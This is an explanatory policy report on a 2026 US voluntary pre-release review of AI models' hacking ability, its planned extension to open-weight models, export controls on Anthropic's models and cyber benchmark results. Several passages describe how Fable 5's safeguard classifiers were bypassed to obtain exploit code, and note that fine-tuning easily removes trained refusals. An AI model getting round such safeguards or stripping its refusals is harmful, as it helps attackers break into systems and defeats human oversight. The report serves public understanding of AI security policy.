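# The White House plan to extend pre-release cyber checks to frontier open-weight AI models

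## What was reported, and why open weights make a difference

In 2026 the United States government set up a voluntary review of the strongest AI models. Developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they start to release it, so that officials can test how well it hacks into computer systems. President Trump ordered the review in June, and officials finished the framework for it in early August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework left out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House planned to change the framework in the coming months to cover any open model that reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, stressed that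 this was not yet a requirement, and that the White House had published no revised text or thresholds and had not explained how developers of open models would take part. The August framework was also still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts the next piece of text badly. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned, including grammar and knowledge of software flaws. Open models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. At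 one byte per weight, the largest would take up about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send text in through a website, an app or a programming interface and get text back, without getting access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on the internet. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own or rented computers. They can also train it further on new examples, called fine-tuning, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

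People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use and change it for any purpose. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source most of the software world follows, also requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open AI, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none met the data requirement. Some licences also restrict commercial use, as Gillin notes. Mozilla does describe a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published its model's weights, data and training code together. But the usual open release is closer to a finished program than to its source code, because users can run and alter the model but can't see how it was made.

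The missing data probably matter little for a hacking test, since a tester, like an attacker, needs only the weights to run the model.

### Cyber capability

The review is about cyber capability, which is roughly how much of a break-in a model can carry out. Splitting a break-in into steps is useful because a model can be good at one step and poor at another.

An attacker starts by finding a security flaw, called a vulnerability. For example, a program might set aside memory for 100 characters of a user's name but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. Finding a vulnerability mostly means reading a lot of code or feeding a program strange inputs until something breaks.

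The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit. Often the spill only crashes the program. To do more, the attacker must craft an input that makes the program run instructions they choose, and modern operating systems have defences against this. A working attack may therefore need to chain several flaws together.

The last step is to carry the attack through a network. An exploit gives access to one machine, which seldom holds anything valuable. The intruder then has to look around, collect passwords, move to other machines without setting off alarms, and back out of dead ends. This takes long planning more than a single clever idea. AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision, become relevant at this step. Rogue agents had already breached companies only weeks before the framework was completed, according to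 Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

Defenders want the same skill because the first two steps of their work are nearly identical to an attacker's. A company that wants to fix its software has to find the flaw, and often has to build the exploit too, to learn whether the flaw is dangerous enough to fix this week. Anthropic announced in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the company had by then shared the model with 50 organisations, which were using it to find and patch holes in their own software. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a similar purpose in places. In it, the president tells officials to help rural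 hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is a model for vetted defenders that does work general-purpose models often refuse, such as checking that an exploit works (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*). In OpenAI's internal testing, it completed 95% of advanced cyber requests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap presumably exists because the standard model refuses requests it could complete. If so, training to refuse is a good part of what keeps an ordinary model from being a hacking tool.

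The advantage therefore goes mostly to whichever side finds a flaw first. Once a defender finds and patches a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against people who install the patch. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for getting such models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) looks back on an autumn wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He takes reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, but expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

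### What release changes

The developer of a closed model can still act after launch. Anthropic screens the questions people put to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A developer can also withhold a model from most customers. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

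The developer can also withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users in June, after the government issued an export control order on the 12th. The government lifted the curbs around the start of July, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Withdrawal stops further use of a model, though it can't undo what users have already done with it.

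None of this works once other people have a copy of the weights. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies will still run. The filters around a closed model aren't part of the weights. The model's refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them, and *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found this surprisingly easy. A licence can forbid misuse, but it only restrains people who choose to comply with it.

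Hardware costs partly limit who can use the most capable open models, because a three-terabyte file is cheap to store but not to run. Using a general index of model ability, Mozilla puts the best open model that runs on one server ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below. A lone hobbyist therefore gets a noticeably weaker model, but a state, or a criminal group that can rent a few servers, is barely affected.

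People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that release cannot be undone. For Darth Sahara, it makes a check before release much more important for open models than for closed ones, because open models are so hard to limit afterwards. Tech Brew suggests that it may be a reason for the exemption, since a safety review is "pretty toothless" if anyone can strip out the safeguards, especially when the review is voluntary. Which view is right depends on what the government tests. If officials only check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, they will learn little about the model that people will be running a month later. Testing what the model can do without refusals would give results that still hold after the download, at least as a lower bound, since users may also train new skills in.

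Even a good test would inform the government without letting it block a release, because the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. The more practical benefit may be extra time for defenders. The developer of a closed model can give defenders access first, but open weights become available to attackers and defenders at the same time, so any head start for defenders has to come before publication.

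### Why people want open weights anyway

The same property makes open weights attractive to users. A bank or a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its customers' records to anyone else. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) lists control over cost, data location and model behaviour among the attractions for banks and retailers. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names much the same motives and warns that many organisations adopt the models without dealing with the risks. They would still need to manage those risks after a government check, since much depends on what a company lets its copy of the model access.

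A local model also works where there is no connection. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Mozilla also cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It does so under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A large AI company seems unlikely to have made either product.

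Price matters more to most businesses. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one in general ability (which is not the same as hacking ability), at 60% of the price. Many tasks do not need the best model. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes a tool for building apps, told Gillin that firms using top models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street". But anyone who has to buy or rent the machines saves less than list prices suggest. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla reports, high infrastructure and computing costs were the most common complaint about working with open models, at 27%.

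Use of open-weight models has still grown very fast. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many different models, showing that the open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are better evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy than of AI use as a whole.

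Researchers value open weights because they can retrain a model, combine it with another, or study how it works internally without asking the developer's permission. Some experts also argue that openness makes models safer, by analogy with open-source software, which outsiders can inspect. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can read three trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, whom *Media Monitor* cites, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The events of June 2026 partly support her. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, every business that had built on them lost them at once, whatever it was using them for. A business with its own copy of an open model would have carried on. A developer that can recall a model can cut off an attacker, but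 everyone else who depends on the model may lose it too, and it seems hard to have that safeguard without the risk.

### The agencies

The main American body for testing commercial models is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its independence is in some doubt because an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White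 House office. Its British counterpart, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the government. It was one of the two offices behind the June request to OpenAI. Sean Cairncross headed it while the framework was being developed. He left in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

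The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under the order, its director decides, after consulting ONCD and others, which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, a consulting role in designing the review.

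## May to July 2026: the executive order and the first restricted releases

### From deregulation to early access

Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building", not by worrying about safety. But by early May 2026, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before launch, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

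The main cause of the executive order was the hacking ability of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and let only selected partners use, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what the model meant for their industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes federal agencies scrambling for access to the model while a private company chose who could use it. OpenAI soon had a model of similar ability and its own programme for selected defenders, so an agreement with Anthropic alone could not solve the government's problem.

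Reaching an agreement with Anthropic was already awkward because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". By May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Others wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, which is roughly what the order provided. The leading companies cooperated with the planning. Sources at those companies told Axios that they hoped to avoid harsher measures and wanted help getting defensive tools to defenders faster.

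The government already had a way to test models before release. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, under the Biden administration, and a spokesperson told Axios that these continued on updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

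CSIS expected the executive order to change little in practice for the five large developers because they already had agreements of this kind. The order would mostly add agencies, a classified threshold and a shared process for choosing early users.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

The White House planned a signing ceremony for Thursday 21 May and invited the leaders of the big AI companies. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

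Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He added that it "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). It is less clear who changed his mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, and his call to Trump seems undisputed. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk denied any part in the decision and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign.

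Sacks objected less to what the draft order required than to the possibility that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the leaked draft, which already ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the order Trump later signed.

The draft, which allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, also drew practical complaints. One industry source asked Axios whether a developer could share the model during that time with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests. The source also did not see why the Treasury should take a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, a job that usually falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favoured the draft, conceded that a company taking part would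 release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the work. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers released six models in a recent three-month period, so all six could have been waiting for 90-day reviews at the same time.

Still, they thought these drawbacks were worth accepting, because they expected officials would otherwise keep seeking access through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

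The industry was not united against the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's supporters were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, whereas the draft had named only the head of NIST, who works under the secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost overall, since Trump had signed "practically the same document".

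### What section 3 provides

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer systems. The review of AI models is in section 3, which gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the work. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the head of NIST).

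Clause (a) requires the officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess how capable models are at hacking, and to decide the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks. Keeping the benchmark secret presumably makes it harder for developers to train for the test, and avoids telling adversaries which skills worry the NSA. But it also means that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

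The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the head of CISA, and others in the Department of War. Commerce and NIST are not on this second list, so the department with the most experience of testing commercial models has a say in designing the process but no named role in deciding the threshold. It is not entirely clear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or judging each model against it. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models cross it.

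Clause (b) covers the voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition and, if it does, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer could also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The order makes government access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the terms to later negotiation. Insider risk is the danger that an official or contractor with legitimate access copies the model. This would do serious harm to the developer of a closed model, since someone could publish the stolen weights and make the model open. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier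 AI Models* advises companies to negotiate carefully over how the government handles weights and trade secrets, and over who else receives them. The developer of an open-weight model would have less to protect because it plans to publish the weights anyway, but it would still want to prevent a leak before launch.

In the Federal Register text, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". (The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government as a trusted partner too.) WilmerHale and *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) instead describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the stage in which the other trusted partners have the model and the public does not. A developer might give the government 30 days,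 then give a group of banks and security firms another month before launching publicly. The government's period could also be much shorter, because the order sets no minimum.

The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models, since it defines a covered frontier model by hacking ability alone. The disclaimer in clause (c) even mentions the "publication" of models, a natural word for putting weights online, alongside their release and distribution. So the exemption for open-weight models came from the officials who wrote the framework in the summer, and they should be able to end it without a new order from the president. The process suits closed models better, though, because it assumes a release in stages. The developer of an open model could first send the file privately to trusted partners, but would have to rely on every one of them not to share the weights.

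Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Under preclearance, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing a model.

The ban limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those laws, on export controls, to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that felt pushed into the review could not sue on the basis of clause (c) alone.

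### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

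At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

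Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, using prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

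Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could check it. If it is right, the government shut down a closed model over help that people could also get from models it could not recall.

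The government's side is harder to assess because it has explained less. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared testimony for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, describes the bureau's mission as safeguarding critical technology and supply chains. Committee members asked him about Anthropic, and Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When Jayapal pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI.

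That seems slightly inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both could be true, because CAISI may have thought the safeguards were very good but still seen some remaining risk, or it may have formed its view of them after the letter. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing CAISI's assessment.

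Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce had often sent such letters to American chip companies about specific customers in China. This one covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review had taken place.

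Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that Lutnick's letter conflicted with earlier BIS guidance. The letter treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that a foreigner who uses a program remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, has not received an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

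The government relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

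In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This fix would not have been available if Fable 5 had been an open-weight model.

In the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers. Section 3 invites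 developers to do something similar voluntarily, but Anthropic made its promise while export controls still applied to its best models or had only just ended.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

On Wednesday 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. He thought this was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. Axios describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke with Altman the same day and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

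A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability, not because government policy had become tougher. So officials were already treating the two companies' models as a single class in June, and they would later describe the trigger for including open-weight models in the same way.

Accounts of the arrangement differ in tone. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. In its public announcement of 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote more softly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company told Fortune that it supplied names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). A source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6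 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how the process felt inside the company, since he was explaining a delay to his own staff and had less reason to be diplomatic.

The preview began with about 20 partners, according to Bloomberg reporting that Quartz (2026) cites. It lasted just under two weeks. OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 7 July that the model would launch publicly that Thursday. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports, citing a single source, that the administration had approved the launch after more testing. The public learned of the approval from the press and OpenAI. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, as Politis'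 *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* notes.

After the launch on 9 July, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). His tone was friendlier than in June. But the coverage does not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge whether the two weeks made the model any safer.

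### How voluntary the review is

The government says companies are free to take part or not. PBS reports that on the day of the signing the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and added that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the ban on licensing and contrasts the order with the "top-down" approach of the Biden years.

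Lawyers who read the order in its first days mostly agreed that it gave the government limited formal power over developers. WilmerHale found that the order gave the government no veto over launches and left developers in control of when they release. Haug Partners doubted that the president could compel companies to take part without new legislation. The firms that expected pressure on developers thought it would build gradually. WilmerHale expected the framework's terms to enter government procurement standards and contracts. Ropes & Gray thought that once most large developers took part, staying out would begin to look negligent.

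The pressure came much sooner, from export law. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next AI company come forward if it was unwilling. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could use them on a developer that bypassed the process in the June order.

This statement is the strongest evidence on the question because it comes from the official who runs export controls, speaking to Congress about this order. He was answering a question, not issuing a written rule, and he may have meant to reassure a worried congressman more than to warn companies. Still, a company's lawyers would have to take it seriously. Declining the review breaks no law, and the order sets no penalty for it, but a developer that declines risks a letter from Commerce like the one Anthropic received,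 which took effect at once and kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

The legal force of that threat remains unclear. Mayer Brown's doubts about remote access would also apply to the next letter, and a court might agree with them. But a company with a new model to sell can't easily wait for a ruling. Anthropic publicly objected to the directive and complied the same day.

Cooperation does not guarantee a smooth release either. In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. It had also spent much of the spring working with the White House on the approach behind the order. Commerce still restricted its models three days after launch. OpenAI's case went better, perhaps because the government raised its concerns before the launch. A finished framework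 might make it normal to raise concerns before launch, which would benefit developers even if they felt they had little choice about joining.

OpenAI took part but objected. In its June announcement, the company wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders who need them. It called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. The objection about defenders has some merit, because the order is meant to give them a head start but a list of about 20 approved partners leaves out nearly all of them. However, the limited preview also delays attackers' access, and two weeks is a short delay.

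*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes two critics who objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" that would give officials more ways to control AI. The order imposes almost nothing, as Sanders complained, but officials used other powers to get what they wanted, much as Thierer feared.

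Ball called the result an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Other critics objected that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials could favour one company over another without explaining why. Some suspected that officials had already disfavoured Anthropic, given its quarrel with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown this, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against it.

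One remedy would be a law. Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to take part in evaluations run by the Department of Energy. Anthropic also asked for legislation on the day it switched its models off. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" process. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could take a more modest step by itself and publish an export control with the technical thresholds in it, so that every developer knows what worries the government. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

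The pressure that worked on Anthropic and OpenAI would work less well on many developers of open-weight models. Commerce could threaten an American developer with a licence requirement before it published its weights, but the requirement would come too late once other people had copies. A Chinese developer has less to fear from an American export letter, and taking part would mean submitting its model to a foreign intelligence service. Ropes & Gray expects even developers in friendlier countries to face objections at home if they hand their models to the NSA for classified tests.

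## June and July 2026: what "GPT-5.6 level" means and how far behind open models were

The government would have reason to review an open model only once it was good enough at hacking. The reported threshold is the level of GPT-5.6 and the Mythos models, but the White House has not published a score for it. The best available guide is the tests that the developers and UK AISI ran on those models, along with open models' results on some of the same tests that summer.

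### What GPT-5.6 and the Mythos models scored

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's launch announcement of 9 July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports cyber scores for all three.

The ExploitBench score is probably the most useful of these. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a longer report on the models' risks, describes the set-up. The model gets the flawed source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that later fixed it, so it only has to build the attack. Grading software checks for 16 milestones. The early ones are reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later ones involve reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and the last is arbitrary code execution,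 meaning the attacker can make the program run any instructions.

The score is the share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches, averaged over the 41 flaws. Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports 78% for Mythos 5. A model could pass most of the milestones on every flaw without ever taking control of anything, so the score is not an attack success rate. Mythos 5 reached full code execution on somewhat more than half of the flaws.

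ExploitGym is stricter. It has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret from another machine. It gets no credit for partial progress. Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with two hours for each and 33.7% with six, while GPT-5.5's best result was 15.1%.

Both of those tests cover exploitation, while SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws. The model gets an old version of a browser's JavaScript engine, with some hints about where to look and what kind of error to expect, and has to write an input that triggers the right bug. Sol did this for 71.2% of 183 flaws, and GPT-5.5 for 45.8%. OpenAI also ran 63 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a small practice system to retrieve hidden text. Sol solved 96.7% of them, so a stronger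 model could score only slightly higher.

Which models seem to belong in the same class depends heavily on the test. In CyberGym, a model reads a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, but Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to everyone, was only slightly behind at 78.1%. Anthropic also gave the three models crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and had them build exploits that could read and copy a secret. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Officials would have trouble using the CyberGym results to explain why they worried about Mythos 5 and not Opus 4.8, but the Firefox results make the reason obvious.

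Some evidence suggests that officials were not going by CyberGym. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), published while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5. OpenAI was able to go ahead with that model. Perhaps the government cared more about a model's ability to exploit bugs than its ability to reproduce them, or about who would get access. Neither the White House nor OpenAI explained the difference in treatment when Axios asked.

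Even on a single benchmark, a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. Anthropic's system card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 34% on ExploitBench, while OpenAI reports 47.9%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 69% and OpenAI 74.2%. One likely reason is that OpenAI combines the milestones from five attempts at each flaw and Anthropic from three, and extra attempts can only add milestones. Testers can also change the result by giving a model more time or telling it to continue when it stops early. The gap for GPT-5.5 is about 14 points, more than half of the improvement OpenAI reports from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. So a threshold of, say, 73.5% on ExploitBench would mean little unless officials also specified the number of attempts, the budget and the software around the model.

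"GPT-5.6 level" doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model is meant. Luna scored 33.2% on ExploitBench, less than half of Sol's score and below GPT-5.5, but OpenAI puts all three models in the same cybersecurity risk category, "High". The reported trigger presumably refers to Sol, since a threshold at Luna's level would be below models that were already public, but no one has said so.

### Real software and simulated networks

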